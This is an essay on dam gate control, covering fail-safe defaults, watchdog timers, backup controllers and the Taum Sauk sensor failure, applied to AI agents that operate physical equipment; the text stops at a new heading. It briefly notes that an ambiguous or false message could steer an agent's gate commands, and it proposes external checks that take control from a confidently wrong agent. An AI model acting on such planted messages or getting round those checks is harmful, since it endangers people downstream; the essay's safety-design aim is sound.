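# What dam gate control teaches about fail-safe defaults and interlocks for AI agents

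## Gated dams, their controls, and AI agents with actuators

A spillway carries surplus water past a dam and into the river below. Some spillways are simple overflow sills, while others have gates, which are steel barriers that an operator or a controller can move to release water or hold it back. A gate that stays shut in a flood can destroy the dam, and a gate that opens without warning can drown people on the riverbank, so engineers add safeguards. These include fail-safe designs, in which the failures engineers expect lead to the less dangerous state, and interlocks, which block or force an action when a specified condition holds, whatever the main controller commands.

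AI agents now raise the same problem. An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. Some agents have begun to operate actuators, which are devices such as pumps, valves, heaters and motors that turn a command into physical action. These agents' sensors and judgment will sometimes be wrong. Dam operators have long dealt with such errors and have documented much of that experience.

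### From level sensor to gate

Gates let a dam store more water. Water flows over an ungated sill only when the reservoir is higher than the sill, so the owner must leave the space above the sill empty for floods. A gate lets the owner store water in that space, but its machinery has to work during a storm. In its bulletin on operating dams' hydraulic works, the International Commission on Large Dams (ICOLD, 2017) concludes that "the best hydraulic appurtenances are those that do not exist" and recommends that owners choose an ungated overflow wherever they can afford it.

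Spillways from the 1930s to the 1960s mostly have vertical lift gates, which slide up and down in guides. Radial gates, which are curved plates on pivoting arms, have since become the dominant type, according to *Refurbishing and Upgrading Old Spillway Gate Installations* (Lewin, Ballard and To, 2006). Either kind is moved by a hoist, which may be an electric motor that winds chains or wire ropes, or a hydraulic cylinder. A hydraulic cylinder applies a large force slowly and needs no brakes, gearboxes or hoisting drums, according to the trade magazine NS Energy. Some gates need no electricity because rising water lifts a float that operates the gate.

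ICOLD's bulletin describes one automatic dam in full, Caderousse on the Rhône in France. It has eight radial gates, each 22 m wide and about 12 m high. The flood that comes roughly once a year carries about 200 times the reservoir's usable storage, so the dam has to pass floodwater on as it arrives.

Instruments measure the water level at several points in the reservoir, the flow at dams and gauging stations upstream, and the flow through the gates and turbines. They send the readings to a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that runs fixed logic. The controller calculates how much water should be arriving, compares that with the measured flow, and works out how far to move the gates to keep the level that the operating rules require. For river flows between 2,285 and 3,850 m³/s, for example, the rules require the level at a point 10 km upstream of the dam to stay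 within 10 cm of a set value. Every 100 seconds, the controller reruns a numerical model that predicts how the gate movements will change the level. The controller then sends the order to the hoist. At many dams, a position sensor on the gate sends back how far the gate has actually moved.

Two more layers, a basic automatic system and the staff, stand outside this loop. The automatic system is on the dam itself, fully independent of the main computer, and moves the gates if the reservoir gets too high or too low. Four staff are on call, at the plant or at home, and a control centre in Lyon watches all 18 of the operating company's Rhône schemes around the clock. If too many readings drop out, the data stray too far from reality, or the computer crashes, an alarm goes off and the operator must switch to manual control. The company also sets a river flow for each scheme above which someone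 has to be in the control room, and it can lower that limit for a while after a software change. The dam can get power from the main supply, the hydroelectric plant or a fuel-driven generator.

### The water balance

One equation governs the level of any reservoir:

A · dH/dt = I − Q

Here A is the surface area of the water, H its level, t the time, I the inflow and Q the outflow. The level rises when inflow exceeds outflow, and for the same difference it rises more slowly when the surface area is larger.

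Suppose a reservoir has a surface of 10 km² (10 million m²) and stands 2 m below the highest level its dam can safely hold. The river brings in 2,000 m³/s. The gates are partly open and release 1,000 m³/s, though they could release 2,500 m³/s if fully open. The surplus of 1,000 m³/s raises the water by 0.1 mm a second, or 0.36 m an hour. If nobody adjusts the gates, the water reaches the limit in about 5.6 hours.

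That is enough time if the gates work, because opening them fully turns the rise into a fall of 0.18 m an hour. But the margin is thin. If the capacity comes from five equal gates and one is stuck shut, the other four can release exactly 2,000 m³/s and hold the level steady. With two stuck, the water keeps rising at 0.18 m an hour even when the other three are fully open. If the inflow climbs to 3,000 m³/s while the release stays the same, the 5.6 hours shrink to 2.8, and opening all five gates can only slow the rise.

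Operators also use the equation in reverse, inferring the inflow from the outflow and the rate at which the level changes: I = Q + A · dH/dt. They often cannot measure the whole inflow directly, particularly where many tributaries enter a reservoir. This is common practice. Among the 120 dams in ICOLD's survey, the rate of change of the level was the most widely used factor in deciding gate movements (71 dams), ahead of the level itself (62). The rate is hard to measure accurately, however. In the example the surface rises only 3 cm in five minutes, and wind and waves can easily hide part of that. An error of 1 cm over those five minutes throws the inflow estimate off by about 330 m³/s, a sixth of the true value. Over an hour, the same 1 cm error changes the estimate by less than 30 m³/s, but operators have to wait an hour for the result. ICOLD points out that large reservoirs, where the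 rate is hardest to measure, also give operators the most time to respond, because their level moves so slowly. In a small reservoir the rate is easier to measure, but operators have little time to act on it.

### Gates that stay shut and gates that open unasked

If the gates do not open when a flood needs them to, the reservoir can rise until water flows over the top of the dam, which is called overtopping. This often destroys embankment dams, because the flow washes away the earth or rock they are made of. The failure endangers everyone in the valley below, including people who live far from the river. Lewin and colleagues give the example of Machhu II in India, where gates malfunctioned during a catastrophic flood in 1979. The dam overtopped and washed out, and an estimated 2,000 people died. High water can also back up towards homes upstream. Pumps can cause overtopping too. At Taum Sauk,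 an American pumped-storage reservoir, they kept filling the basin until it overtopped.

Most cases of gates staying shut end without disaster. BARPI's *Lessons learned from major events towards improving hydraulic safety* (2016), a study from the French environment ministry's office for industrial accidents, describes one from 2013. At half past midnight a dam lost its external power supply. The hydroelectric plant shut down, so the river's whole flow had to pass the dam. Only one gate was available because of building work, and both of its position sensors ran off the failed supply. Without them the controller could not regulate the reservoir. When an operator arrived half an hour later, the water was 15 cm above its highest permitted level. The operator opened the gate by hand, and the level was back to normal by 1:30 am. This kind of failure is hard to guard against because the same fault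 created the need for the gate and disabled its control.

The opposite failure is a gate that opens without a command, or opens much further or faster than intended. This endangers people in or beside the river just downstream, such as anglers, bathers and boaters, but not the dam. They may have only minutes to get away. A software error can be enough to cause this failure. The US Bureau of Reclamation's *Operational Related Risks* (2019), a set of training slides, lists a case in which an error in the remote control system opened a gate unexpectedly.

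BARPI describes a fuller example from the Rhine in Alsace, also in 2013. A dam operator was testing a new programmable controller, which was supposed to send water into the river's old bed whenever the canal beside it was full. The gates were due to open to some extent that day, but the controller opened them far too quickly. Flow in the old river jumped by 600 m³/s, and the water below the dam rose 1.75 m. A few hours later, a second surge of 470 m³/s endangered three people who had walked out to an island 300 m downstream, in breach of the restrictions there. One reached the German bank and raised the alarm, and rescuers found the other two unhurt. The operator went back to the old controller and found that the risk assessment for the replacement had concentrated on the water level above the dam and neglected the flow below it.

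The example reservoir shows why that omission is easy to make. If all its gates open by mistake, the flow in the river below rises from 1,000 to 2,500 m³/s in the time the gates take to move, while the reservoir drops only 18 cm in the first hour. During this lethal release, an operator whose screen displays only the reservoir level would see a slow and fairly welcome decline.

### How often the controls are involved

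BARPI and BETCGB, the French bureau for the engineering and control of large dams, sorted 405 incidents by the part of the installation mainly involved. Control systems account for 34% of them, spillway gates and valves for 28%, the dam structure for 15% and power supply for 9%. In a set of 99 control-system events, programmable controllers account for 35%, water-level measurement for 20%, telecommunications equipment for 14% and position sensors for 10%.

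These figures should not be read as probabilities, and BARPI warns against doing so. The databases are incomplete, and the same device can behave quite differently from one dam to the next, depending on layout, upkeep and conditions of use. The incident database was also compiled with a preference for events involving gates and controls, which partly explains their high share. The figures can still support a comparison among the control problems in the database, where logic and level measurement come up more often than wiring and buttons.

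Counts of actual dam failures give lower and more scattered numbers. In BETCGB's separate collection of accidents worldwide, 33 of 140 failures by overtopping (23%) involved deficient flood-release equipment. BARPI considers that a sizeable share, since most dams have spillways with no moving parts. Lewin and colleagues cite an estimate that about 13% of dam failures are connected in some way to a spillway gate. A 1983 American figure, also quoted by BARPI, puts accidents from gate or valve malfunction at 2% for embankment dams. These studies count different things, so averaging their figures would be a mistake.

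Controls are not the main source of trouble at every dam. In a reliability assessment of three 50-year-old gate installations, Lewin and colleagues report that control equipment contributes only about 10% of the potential for failure, against roughly 30% for the electric motors and 20% for motors that overload because rollers have seized or debris is in the way. The assessment covers old machinery that might not lift, while the French collection covers many kinds of recent incidents, many of them harmless, at dams with a good deal of automation. Controls probably cause a larger share of the trouble as owners add more of them, though neither source tests this. BARPI notes that extra instruments and automatic controls, which owners install to prevent human error, do not protect against every hazard. In its review of gate and control incidents, human error appears in 10 cases, poor maintenance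 in 56 and faulty design in 77.

During the 1987 floods in southeastern Norway, 19% of dam owners had problems operating their gates, as Lewin and colleagues report from earlier work. Communications failed or faltered for 23%, damage to access roads affected 17%, and 10% had blocked spillways. These percentages count owners, who may each have several gates, and a problem doesn't necessarily mean that a gate never opened. Unlike the French data, though, they cover many dams during the same emergency, when the gates were needed. The problems could also combine, and a jammed gate is much worse when the road to it is impassable and communications are down.

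### AI agents that work actuators

Driverless taxis, which steer and brake in traffic, are the most familiar AI systems with actuators. AI agents in industry have less direct control. Most agents in recent research are built on a large language model (LLM), a system that takes in and produces text. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of LLMs in control systems, finds that they seldom control equipment directly. Where they do, the equipment is slow enough to tolerate delay, and there are no guarantees. The survey's example is a greenhouse trial with live plants.

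Laboratory work is a little further along. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025), Vyas and Mercangöz of Imperial College London had language-model agents set the power of two heaters on a small test rig. The agents held the temperature about as well as a conventional feedback controller. The paper also cites earlier work in which GPT-4 controlled building temperature as well as purpose-trained AI did.

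Several trials involve water. *From Rule-based to Agentic* (2026) describes an agent that operates the pumps of a city drainage system and starts them before the rain arrives. *Mimir* (2026) describes an irrigation agent whose language model never sends commands directly to the actuator.

AI mostly advises at reservoirs and sea gates. In Ningbo, China, a forecasting model updates its recommended releases every fiveminutes, and human dispatchers then adjust the flow, according to Global Times' *Chinese cities turn to AI forecasts, smart radar networks* (2026). People also still decide when to move the gates between Denmark's Ringkøbing Fjord and the North Sea. In *Safe and Near-Optimal Gate Control* (2026), Kristjansen, Larsen and colleagues trained a controller for those gates. In a computer model of the fjord, it met the safety requirements, while a simpler baseline did not.

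Automatic gates already exist, as at Caderousse, but an AI agent would be a different kind of controller. A programmable controller takes in numbers from known instruments and issues commands from a short list, such as moving a gate a certain distance or sounding an alarm. The same readings and internal state always lead to the same command, and an engineer can read the program and check it against a list of conditions.

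An agent's inputs can include ordinary language. Vyas and Mercangöz count this as a strength, because the model can use text logs, sensor descriptions and questions from staff. An operator could tell the agent that a gate is under repair, whereas a controller would need a signal for that. But an ambiguous maintenance note or a false message can also change how the agent operates the gate.

An agent's actions are also more open-ended. Depending on its tools, it might change a set point, write a new control script or phone someone instead of moving anything. Designers can restrict these actions. For example, the agent in *Neuro-Agentic Control* (2026), which works on a water-treatment process, can propose only how much to drain and for how long. Each such restriction makes the agent easier to check but removes some of the flexibility that was the reason for using it.

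There is a serious argument for that flexibility. Vyas and Mercangöz point out that operators have the least practice with rare faults, which often arrive with a flood of alarms. Fixed rules handle these faults badly because nobody wrote a rule for them. An agent that can reason about an unfamiliar fault would be worth having then, but nobody can have tested it on that fault beforehand.

Part of the unpredictability is randomness. *LLM-Steered Power Allocation for Parallel QPSK-AWGN Channels* (2026), a telecommunications paper, calls language models "inherently stochastic", meaning that the same input can produce different outputs. Designers can suppress most of this randomness, and Vyas and Mercangöz chose settings that did. But a model that always produces the same output for the same input may still produce a surprising one for an input nobody has tried, and nobody can try them all. In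 Vyas and Mercangöz's planning tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o and its smaller version found a valid recovery route in every case, given up to five rounds of correction. The researchers still list lapses in following instructions among the failures they saw. Those models date from 2024, and newer ones are far more capable. Greater capability should make errors rarer, but designers still won't have a list of everything the agent might do.

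Fixed-logic controllers share some of the risks of AI agents. ICOLD observes that the main risk of malfunction in complex automatic systems comes more from software than from hardware, and that a second computer does not protect against a badly written program. The new controller on the Rhine used fixed logic, but it still sent a wave down the river because its test criteria covered only the water above the dam. Engineers could correct that by adding the downstream flow to the criteria and rerunning the tests. They would need to do the same for an agent that reads free text and can choose from many actions, but they could not then assume that the list of criteria was complete.

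## Choosing the default state when power, signal or confidence is lost

Every gate has a default state, whether or not anyone planned it. This is the position or behaviour that equipment takes when it loses power, signal or valid instructions. A fail-open device opens fully, a fail-closed device shuts, and some devices hold their last position.

*Fail Positions*, a design guide on a trade website for water engineers, advises them to specify one of these positions rather than just "fail-safe". Engineers may take that term to mean a valve that opens if they worry about pressure, or one that closes if they worry about spills. The guide recommends fail-closed valves for chlorine and acid, so that a power cut cannot cause a toxic release, and a fail-open valve for a treatment plant's final outlet, so that treated water does not back up.

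### Power, signal and trust

A spring stores energy, so it can still move a valve when the electricity or compressed air fails. A plain electric motor stops, and the valve or gate holds its last position. A battery can drive the motor to a chosen position, but it can go flat without anyone noticing, and the guide recommends springs over batteries for critical valves. A spring can also fail to close a valve if insects nest in the vent of an air-powered actuator and trap the air inside.

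When only the signal fails, the motor still has electricity, so electronics on the actuator can drive the gate to any position an engineer has programmed, such as half open. The same gate can therefore stay where it is in a power cut but move to a set opening when a signal cable breaks. *Fail Positions* recommends that specifications cover the two cases separately.

A controller can also fail while it still has power and working connections, if its readings contradict one another or its program freezes. The gate's wiring can't detect these faults, so someone has to decide in advance which conditions are reasons to stop trusting the controller. The alarm conditions at Caderousse, such as too many missing readings, are an example. On the Rhine in 2013, the operator abandoned the new controller only after it had sent two surges down the river.

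The default also has to cover what happens when power or signal returns. Many controllers add up past errors and use the total to correct the valve's position. During an outage, the total keeps growing even though the valve cannot respond, and when power returns the valve may swing back and forth. The guide recommends freezing or resetting the total during the outage. It also warns against returning equipment to automatic control before conditions have settled.

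### The heartbeat timer

If a controller crashes, its last command may stay in effect, and the gate will respond to it as it would to a normal instruction. To guard against this, engineers have the controller send a short message, called a heartbeat, at regular intervals. Each heartbeat restarts a countdown in a separate device near the gate, called a watchdog timer. If the heartbeats stop, the countdown reaches zero and the device triggers the default state.

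The water balance helps set the length of the countdown. The example reservoir, with its surplus of 1,000 m³/s, rises 0.1 mm a second. If its controller sent a heartbeat every 100 seconds, the interval at which Caderousse reruns its model, and the timer allowed three intervals without one, the water would rise 3 cm before the default took over. A ten-second timer would limit the rise to 1 mm, but it would need much more frequent heartbeats and would go off at every brief fault in the connection. If the default is to open, each false alarm sends a surge downstream.

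But five minutes is far too long if the controller crashes while a gate is moving, because a standing command to run the motor could open the gate fully in that time. Each such command needs its own timer that stops the motor within seconds unless the controller renews the command.

A heartbeat shows only that some part of the program is running. If a separate routine sends it, the messages can continue while the routine that calculates the gate openings is stuck. A better design sends the heartbeat only after the controller has read fresh data and finished a calculation. Even then, the timer will not go off if the controller produces wrong answers on time.

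### Why a spillway gate has no safe position

Lopez (2024), in *ICOLD bulletin regarding Best Practices for Achieving Reliability of Flood Discharge Gates*, writes that flood discharge gates have no safe position, whether open, closed or in between.

The default is easier to choose for a pump that fills a reservoir. If the pump stops, the worst result is usually a water shortage later. Stopping isn't safe for every pump, though, because streets flood when the pumps that drain a city stop during a storm.

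The example reservoir shows how the right default for a gate changes. Its gates can release 2,500 m³/s when fully open. The table assumes that the flow through a gate depends only on how far the gate is open, although in reality the flow also rises with the water level. "Limit" means the highest water level the dam can safely hold.

| Situation when control fails | Gates close | Gates hold | Gates open fully | Least bad default |
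|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry weather: inflow and release 100 m³/s, water 2 m below limit, bathers downstream | Limit in 56 hours | No change | River jumps from 100 to 2,500 m³/s | Hold |
| Rising flood: inflow 2,000 m³/s, release 1,000 m³/s, water 2 m below limit | Limit in 2.8 hours | Limit in 5.6 hours | River jumps to 2,500 m³/s, reservoir falls slowly | Hold while staff travel, then open in steps |
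| Large flood: inflow 2,500 m³/s, release 1,000 m³/s, water 0.5 m below limit | Limit in 33 minutes | Limit in 56 minutes | Reservoir steady, river carries its natural flood | Open, with sirens |
| Flood over: inflow 800 m³/s, release 2,500 m³/s, water 2 m below limit | Limit in 6.9 hours | River stays in flood, reservoir falls 0.6 m an hour | Same as holding | Close in steps until release matches inflow |

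Each of the three fixed positions is badly wrong in at least one row. Holding keeps the river in flood after the rain has ended, even though it looks like the cautious choice. It also depends on an accurate weather forecast. If the gates freeze on the dry day and the inflow then climbs to 2,000 m³/s, the water reaches the limit in under three hours. *Fail Positions* gives the same warning about a valve that sticks at 10% open before a storm.

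The last column nearly reduces to one rule, to pass on the water that arrives and no more. ICOLD's bulletin lists a version of this rule, that outflow must not exceed inflow, among the usual constraints on flood operation. But a gate needs a level reading, a calculation and power to follow it, and those may be what has failed. A default that works without them cannot adjust to the state of the river.

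### Motor hoists and the failure of Tous

A gate with an electric hoist normally stays where it is in a power cut, which protects people on the riverbank. But a closed gate also stays closed if a flood arrives during the power cut, so the dam's safety depends on restoring power.

The usual backup is a diesel generator. Water Power Magazine puts the typical chance that one fails to start and run for an hour at 1 in 25. Two generators would both fail only 1 time in 625 if nothing could disable them together. If the generators fail, a crew can wind the gates by hand, but raising a large gate by half a metre takes one and a half to two hours, even working in relays. In the 5.6 hours available at the example reservoir, one crew could raise one gate by less than 2 m.

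All of these measures failed at Tous, a rockfill dam in eastern Spain with three radial gates. On 20 October 1982, about 500 mm of rain fell over wide areas around the river Júcar, and the storm cut the electricity while the gates were closed. In an ICOLD collection of case histories, the engineer J. Fleitz writes that one of the dam's two diesel generators was under repair and the other would not start. It probably would not start because of flooding. Roig (1990) reports in *Quan el Xúquer va créixer per culpa de Tous*, a magazine report on the later trial, that the only available generator was under water by nine that morning. The staff tried to raise the gates by hand, but the water pressure was too great.

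*Tous Dam (Spain, 1982)*, an engineering case study, puts the reservoir about 11 m below the top of the dam at nine, so there was still time to act, although water was already pouring over the closed gates. The site engineer asked for another generator, but floods had blocked the road and it did not arrive until about two in the afternoon, reportedly too late to help. Water began to flow over the dam just before five, and it failed shortly after seven. The case study attributes eight deaths directly to the failure, while a list of dam failures from the Canadian Geotechnical Society gives 30 to 40.

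It is less clear whether working gates would have saved Tous, but they would probably have given the valley several more hours. At the trial, the public works ministry's head of dams said that the dam would have collapsed anyway. The case study also attributes much of the failure to the spillway's size, since the inflow peaked at up to 9,900 m³/s and the gates could release only about 7,000. But the reservoir had room for another 70 million m³ between its normal level and the top of the dam, which would have taken nearly seven hours to fill at the peak inflow with all the gates open. This is a rough estimate, because gates release less when the water is low and the reservoir may have started above its normal level. Spain's Supreme Court later held the state liable for the failure, essentially for its omissions, according to BOE (2003), the country's official gazette.

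One fault can both send more water to the gates and disable them, as happened in the French power cut of 2013. According to CGS, lightning knocked out the power system at Upriver Dam in Washington State in 1986, and the turbines shut down. The backup power also failed, so the staff could not raise the gates in time and the dam overtopped.

Even with power, a hoist can leave a gate partly open. Lopez describes the 2010 failure of Lake Delhi dam in Iowa, when two gates opened fully but the third stuck after 1.8 m. Water flowed over the embankment and washed out about 60 m of it. Staff had needed a crane to move the gates in earlier floods.

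### Gates that open without electricity

The gates at Victoria Dam in Sri Lanka, by contrast, are counterweighted to open under gravity and need power to close, so a power cut can't keep them shut in a flood. But a fault in the closing system can release water on a dry day, the worst outcome in the first row of the table. Few dams have gates of this kind, according to Water Power Magazine. The design suits a dam that a flood could quickly destroy, above a stretch of river where few people go. If the gates open slowly, anyone there has more time to leave.

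A float-operated gate opens when the reservoir rises above a set level. Some of the water then runs into a chamber beside the gate, where it moves a float or changes the effective weight of a counterweight to open the gate. The mechanism in effect carries out a simple version of the table without electricity, a signal or a program. Unlike the gates at Victoria, it should stay shut in dry weather.

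An automatic gate can still fail, as BARPI's account of a French dam in 2014 shows. During a flood, a flap gate that should have lowered to let water over it did not move, and the reservoir rose to 22 cm above its normal level. Leaves had blocked the grating where water enters the counterweight chamber. As soon as the operator cleared them, the gate came down. The operator now inspects the grating every autumn, when the leaves fall and the river rises.

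This gate had an excellent default for a power cut but none for a blocked inlet. ICOLD also warns of jamming and of "hunting", in which a gate keeps opening and closing because each movement changes the water level that drives it. It recommends very large screens with automatic cleaning, and chambers shaped so that sediment washes out. Float mechanisms and hydraulic power units each feature in six cases in the French incident collection, but this doesn't show that they are equally unreliable, because the collection doesn't include how many of each are in use.

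### Backup controllers and the 2013 power cut

A separate backup controller can work better than a fixed position if it has its own power and readings and its settings are right. It can also be much simpler than the main system. According to Water Power Magazine, Pyke and Grant suggested at ICOLD's 2000 congress keeping simplified operating rules in reserve for when methods that rely on live upstream data fail.

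The French dam that lost its external power in 2013 had a backup controller and a float-operated gate. But according to ARIA, the French government's accident database, workers had locked the lift gates closed and isolated the float-operated gate during building work. That left only the central gate, and the power cut had disabled both of its position sensors.

The backup controller was supposed to open the central gate if the water got too high, but BARPI found that its trigger levels were higher than intended. The reservoir had only just reached those levels when the operator arrived and lowered the gate by hand.

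Afterwards the operator changed the default for the rest of the work. Staff would lower the central gate at the end of each day, so that if the power failed overnight, the gate would already be letting water through. This gave up some water, but if the gate got stuck, it would be in a safer position. The regulator also asked for a backup for every control device and a check on what could disable several at once.

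In a similar incident in 2014, also in BARPI's study, the backup responded but too slowly. During tests on a telecommunications link, two employees accidentally cut the dam's 48-volt supply. This disabled the main controller and its connection to the power plant. Two of the four gates were already out of service, and the backup controller did not open the other two far enough in time. Water spilled over the tops of the gates until a technician arrived and opened them by hand.

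### Spillways with no gate

An ungated spillway has no default to choose. The flow over its sill depends only on the height of the water, and the standard formula is approximately

Q = 2 · L · H^1.5

where Q is the flow in m³/s, L the length of the sill in metres and H the height of the water above it in metres. To pass 2,500 m³/s with the water 2 m above the sill, the example reservoir would need a sill about 440 m long. If the water could rise 4 m above it, 156 m would be enough. Leaving that height empty for floods would cost the owner 20 million m³ of storage with the long sill and 40 million with the short one.

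An ungated spillway can still be too small for an extreme flood. It also cannot lower the reservoir below the sill, so a dam that starts to leak needs another outlet.

Tous nearly had this kind of spillway. Roig reports that an earlier design had a fixed sill and that the engineer Salvador Madrigal changed it to gates in 1973. Lawyers for the victims said the change was meant to save money. The dam was rebuilt in 1996 with a gateless spillway large enough for the greatest flood that engineers considered possible.

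### "When unsure, stop"

Stopping when unsure is the obvious default for an AI agent, and it works well for some equipment. The heaters in Vyas and Mercangöz's test rig can switch off, and an irrigation system can usually skip a watering. Even then, the design must specify what the actuator does when the agent stops. If the agent only stops sending commands, a heater on full power may stay there, so the heater needs a heartbeat timer that switches it off when the agent's signals stop.

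If an agent controlling a spillway stops sending commands, the gates stay in their last position, which is reasonable on a dry day but dangerous in a flood. The agent is also most likely to be unsure in a flood, when sensors drop out, messages conflict and the river behaves in ways rarely seen in past records. A trial in quiet weather could therefore show that the agent hardly ever stops but reveal very little about how often it would stop in a storm.

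Stopping halfway through a task can be worse than finishing it or never starting. Suppose an agent has to close one gate and open another to replace it. If it closes the first gate, then becomes unsure and stops, the reservoir has lost part of its outflow. If it opens the replacement first, the river gets somewhat more water for a while, which is the lesser danger in a rising flood. On a dry day with bathers below the dam, closing first would be better. Designers therefore need to check every point where the agent might stop, as well as the start and end of the task.

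An agent can also be wrong while confident, and a rule that depends on its uncertainty won't trigger then. So at least some triggers for the default state have to come from outside the agent, such as a heartbeat timer, a check for missing readings or a limit on the water level. When one of them fires, a simple, trusted controller can take over.

Where no position is always safe, the default can be a short plan that the agent or an operator prepares while conditions are still clear. Suppose that in the rising flood, each command to the example reservoir's gates includes a fallback plan for the local controller. If no new command arrives, the controller holds for two hours, then raises the release by 250 m³/s every 20 minutes until the water stops rising. The reservoir would rise 72 cm during the wait and another 18 cm while the gates opened. It would then level off 1.1 m below the limit, with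 the river carrying no more than its natural flow. The same plan could apply when the agent asks a person for a decision and nobody answers.

A plan like this is harder to check than a fixed position, and it can go out of date. If the agent misread the situation, a plan written for a flood could open the gates on a dry day. The local controller should open them only while its own level sensor shows the water rising, and it should discard a plan that is too old. The controller also needs power. If that fails too, the gates will stay where they are, and the dam will have to rely on a float-operated gate or an open sill, if it has one.

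## Redundant sensors and the Taum Sauk overtopping

A controller that follows a fallback plan still relies on a water level sensor, which may be wrong. Engineers usually guard against this with redundancy, installing more sensors than the controller needs. Extra sensors help when they fail separately, but they do little against a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several redundant components together.

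On 14 December 2005, a failure of this kind hid the true water level in the upper reservoir at Taum Sauk, in Missouri. Pumps filled the reservoir until it overflowed and its dam broke. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) asked three independent engineers to find the cause. In *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach*, Hendron, Ehasz and Paul (2006) mainly blame the level instruments, but also the thin safety margin and the lack of a spillway.

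### Three sensors in one pipe

Taum Sauk is a pumped-storage plant. It pumps water up to a mountaintop reservoir, usually at night, and lets it run back down through the turbines when demand for electricity is higher. No river feeds the upper reservoir, and in 2005 it had no spillway, so only stopping the pumps could keep it from overflowing. A ring of rockfill 2 km long held the water in, with a concrete wall 3 m high on top. The rockfill had settled unevenly since 1963, and the top of the lowest wall section had sunk to 1,596.99 ft above sea level, about 2 ft below its design height. (The plant's records are in feet; a foot is about 30 cm.)

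The reservoir leaked, so in autumn 2004 its owner, AmerenUE, covered the inner face with a plastic liner. It also replaced the level instruments. The new main sensors were three pressure transducers hung deep in the reservoir inside a single plastic pipe. Each transducer measured the pressure of the water above it. The controller converted that pressure into a depth and added the sensor's installed height to get the water level, so the level was right only if the sensor stayed at that height.

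The older instruments were bolted to the concrete face. New bolts would have pierced the liner, so the designers tied the pipe to two steel cables anchored only at the top and bottom of the slope. RIZZO, the engineering firm that investigated for the owner, found that the turnbuckles between the pipe and the cables had no locking nuts and some held by less than an inch of thread. Vibration from the moving water could unscrew them.

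Once that happened, the pipe could bow sideways. The sensors hung on cables of fixed length, so a bow pulled them upwards. They then had less water above them and read too low. FERC's *Report of Findings on the Overtopping and Embankment Breach* (2006) estimates from geometry that a sideways bow of about 17 ft would lift the sensors 4 ft. All the sensors in the pipe would rise together, so their readings would still agree.

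According to RIZZO, the switch to new instruments also unintentionally cut the freeboard, the height between the water surface and the lowest point of the dam's crest, from 2 ft to 1 ft. The old painted gauge had sunk about a foot along with the wall, so it showed 1,596 ft when the water was at 1,595 ft. The new sensors showed true heights, but the owner kept 1,596 ft as the full level. FERC adds that the sensors' tolerance, about 0.58 ft either way, was more than half of the remaining freeboard.

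### Warnings in September and October

On 25 September 2005 the remnants of Hurricane Rita drove waves over the wall and washed out gullies up to a foot deep at its base. Two days later the plant superintendent went up to look. The display showed 1,596 ft, but the water was within four inches of the top of the wall. One of the three sensors disagreed with the other two, so staff removed it from the average. They also added 0.4 ft to the average of the other two.

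The correction would have worked if the error had stayed the same. In early October, however, staff saw that the pipe had come loose and bent, and realised this made the readings too low. On 7 October they lowered the reading at which the last pump would stop from 1,596 to 1,594 ft, "so that we won't pump over the reservoir walls", in the words of an internal e-mail. They designed a stiffer mounting and ordered the parts, but had trouble booking a diver, and the repair was postponed until the following spring. In the meantime, according to FERC, staff checked the level by eye only once a week.

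The new setting and the remaining freeboard together allowed for an error of about 3 ft. But the pipe was free to move, so nobody could know how large the error would be on a given night. Hendron and colleagues think the flow from the pumps pushed the pipe sideways and that the pipe tended to straighten when the plant generated power. RIZZO calls the 2 ft reduction too small for that much uncertainty.

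### The night of 13 December

Pumping began at 10:33 pm, and a second pump joined at 11:13. A few minutes later the water-level reading fell 1.5 ft within a minute, although both pumps were running. It then stayed roughly constant for about 12 minutes, while the water must have risen about 2 ft. The most logical explanation, according to Hendron and colleagues, is that the sensors were rising as fast as the water.

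One pump stopped at about 4:40 am. The last stopped at 5:15, when the display showed 1,593.7 ft, just under the automatic limit. The water was about 4 ft higher than displayed and had probably been running over the lowest wall section since about 5:07. The falling water eroded the rockfill at the foot of the wall until part of the dam gave way, and the breach grew to about 220 m wide. The reservoir emptied in about 25 minutes. According to FERC, the flow peaked at about 7,700 m³/s, destroyed the home of a state park superintendent and caught motorists on a highway.

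A better dam might have survived the same mistake. Pumps also overfilled Cabin Creek, a similar reservoir in Colorado without a spillway, but its dam, built of cleaner, compacted rockfill, held. Hendron and colleagues concluded that a spillway able to carry the flow of both pumps would have prevented the failure at Taum Sauk, regardless of the sensor readings.

### The backup probes

Taum Sauk had a second system for this situation. Two conductivity probes hung near the top of the wall, in a different pipe from the pressure sensors. When water touches such a probe, it completes an electrical circuit. The controller can then trip the pumps, which means stopping them automatically because a measurement has crossed a limit. The probes did not depend on the pressure readings and worked properly in tests after the disaster, but they hung too high.

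| Height (ft) | What was there |
|---|---|
| 1,593.7 | Highest reading on the display |
| 1,594.0 | Reading at which the last pump would stop automatically |
| 1,596.0 and 1,596.2 | The two probes as first installed |
| 1,597.0 | Top of the lowest wall section |
| 1,597.4 | Lower probe on the day |
| 1,597.4 to 1,597.5 | Top of the wall at two points where it broke |
| about 1,597.7 | Upper probe on the day, and probably the highest the water reached |
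| 1,598.0 | Top of the wall beside the probes |

Whoever set the probes seems to have measured down from the wall beside them, which was a foot higher than the lowest section of the wall. The tops of 33 sections were below the upper probe. Hendron and colleagues found no record of when or why anyone raised the probes so high, though someone wrote in an October e-mail about choosing heights that ordinary waves would not reach.

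The program had also changed. At first, either probe could trip the pumps as soon as it got wet. On 30 November 2004, two weeks after the reservoir came back into use, the lower probe stopped a pump while the display showed 1,595.0 ft. The next day a contractor's engineer added a delay, so that a probe had to stay wet for 60 seconds. In February 2005 the engineer changed the program again to require both probes to be wet. The engineer had made the same change to a pair of probes near the bottom of the reservoir, and said the upper pair was changed for consistency. The owner believes the change to the bottom pair was meant to prevent false trips.

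Normally the lower of two sensors gives a warning and the higher one trips the machine. At Taum Sauk, only the upper probe could sound the alarm, and the lower probe could not trip the machine on its own. The lower probe was probably under water on the morning of the failure, but no alarm sounded.

With one pump running, a 60-second delay let the water rise only about three quarters of an inch, so the delay mattered much less than the rule that both probes had to be wet to trip the pumps. FERC calculates that if either probe could have tripped them after ten seconds, the lower one would have kept the water at least 3.6 inches lower. Water would still have run over the lowest section, but that section withstood a deeper flow during the actual overtopping. Where the dam broke, the water would barely have reached the top of the wall. The original either-probe rule might therefore have saved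 the dam even with the probes too high. RIZZO concludes that probes at their design heights would probably have prevented the release.

### Missed trips and false trips

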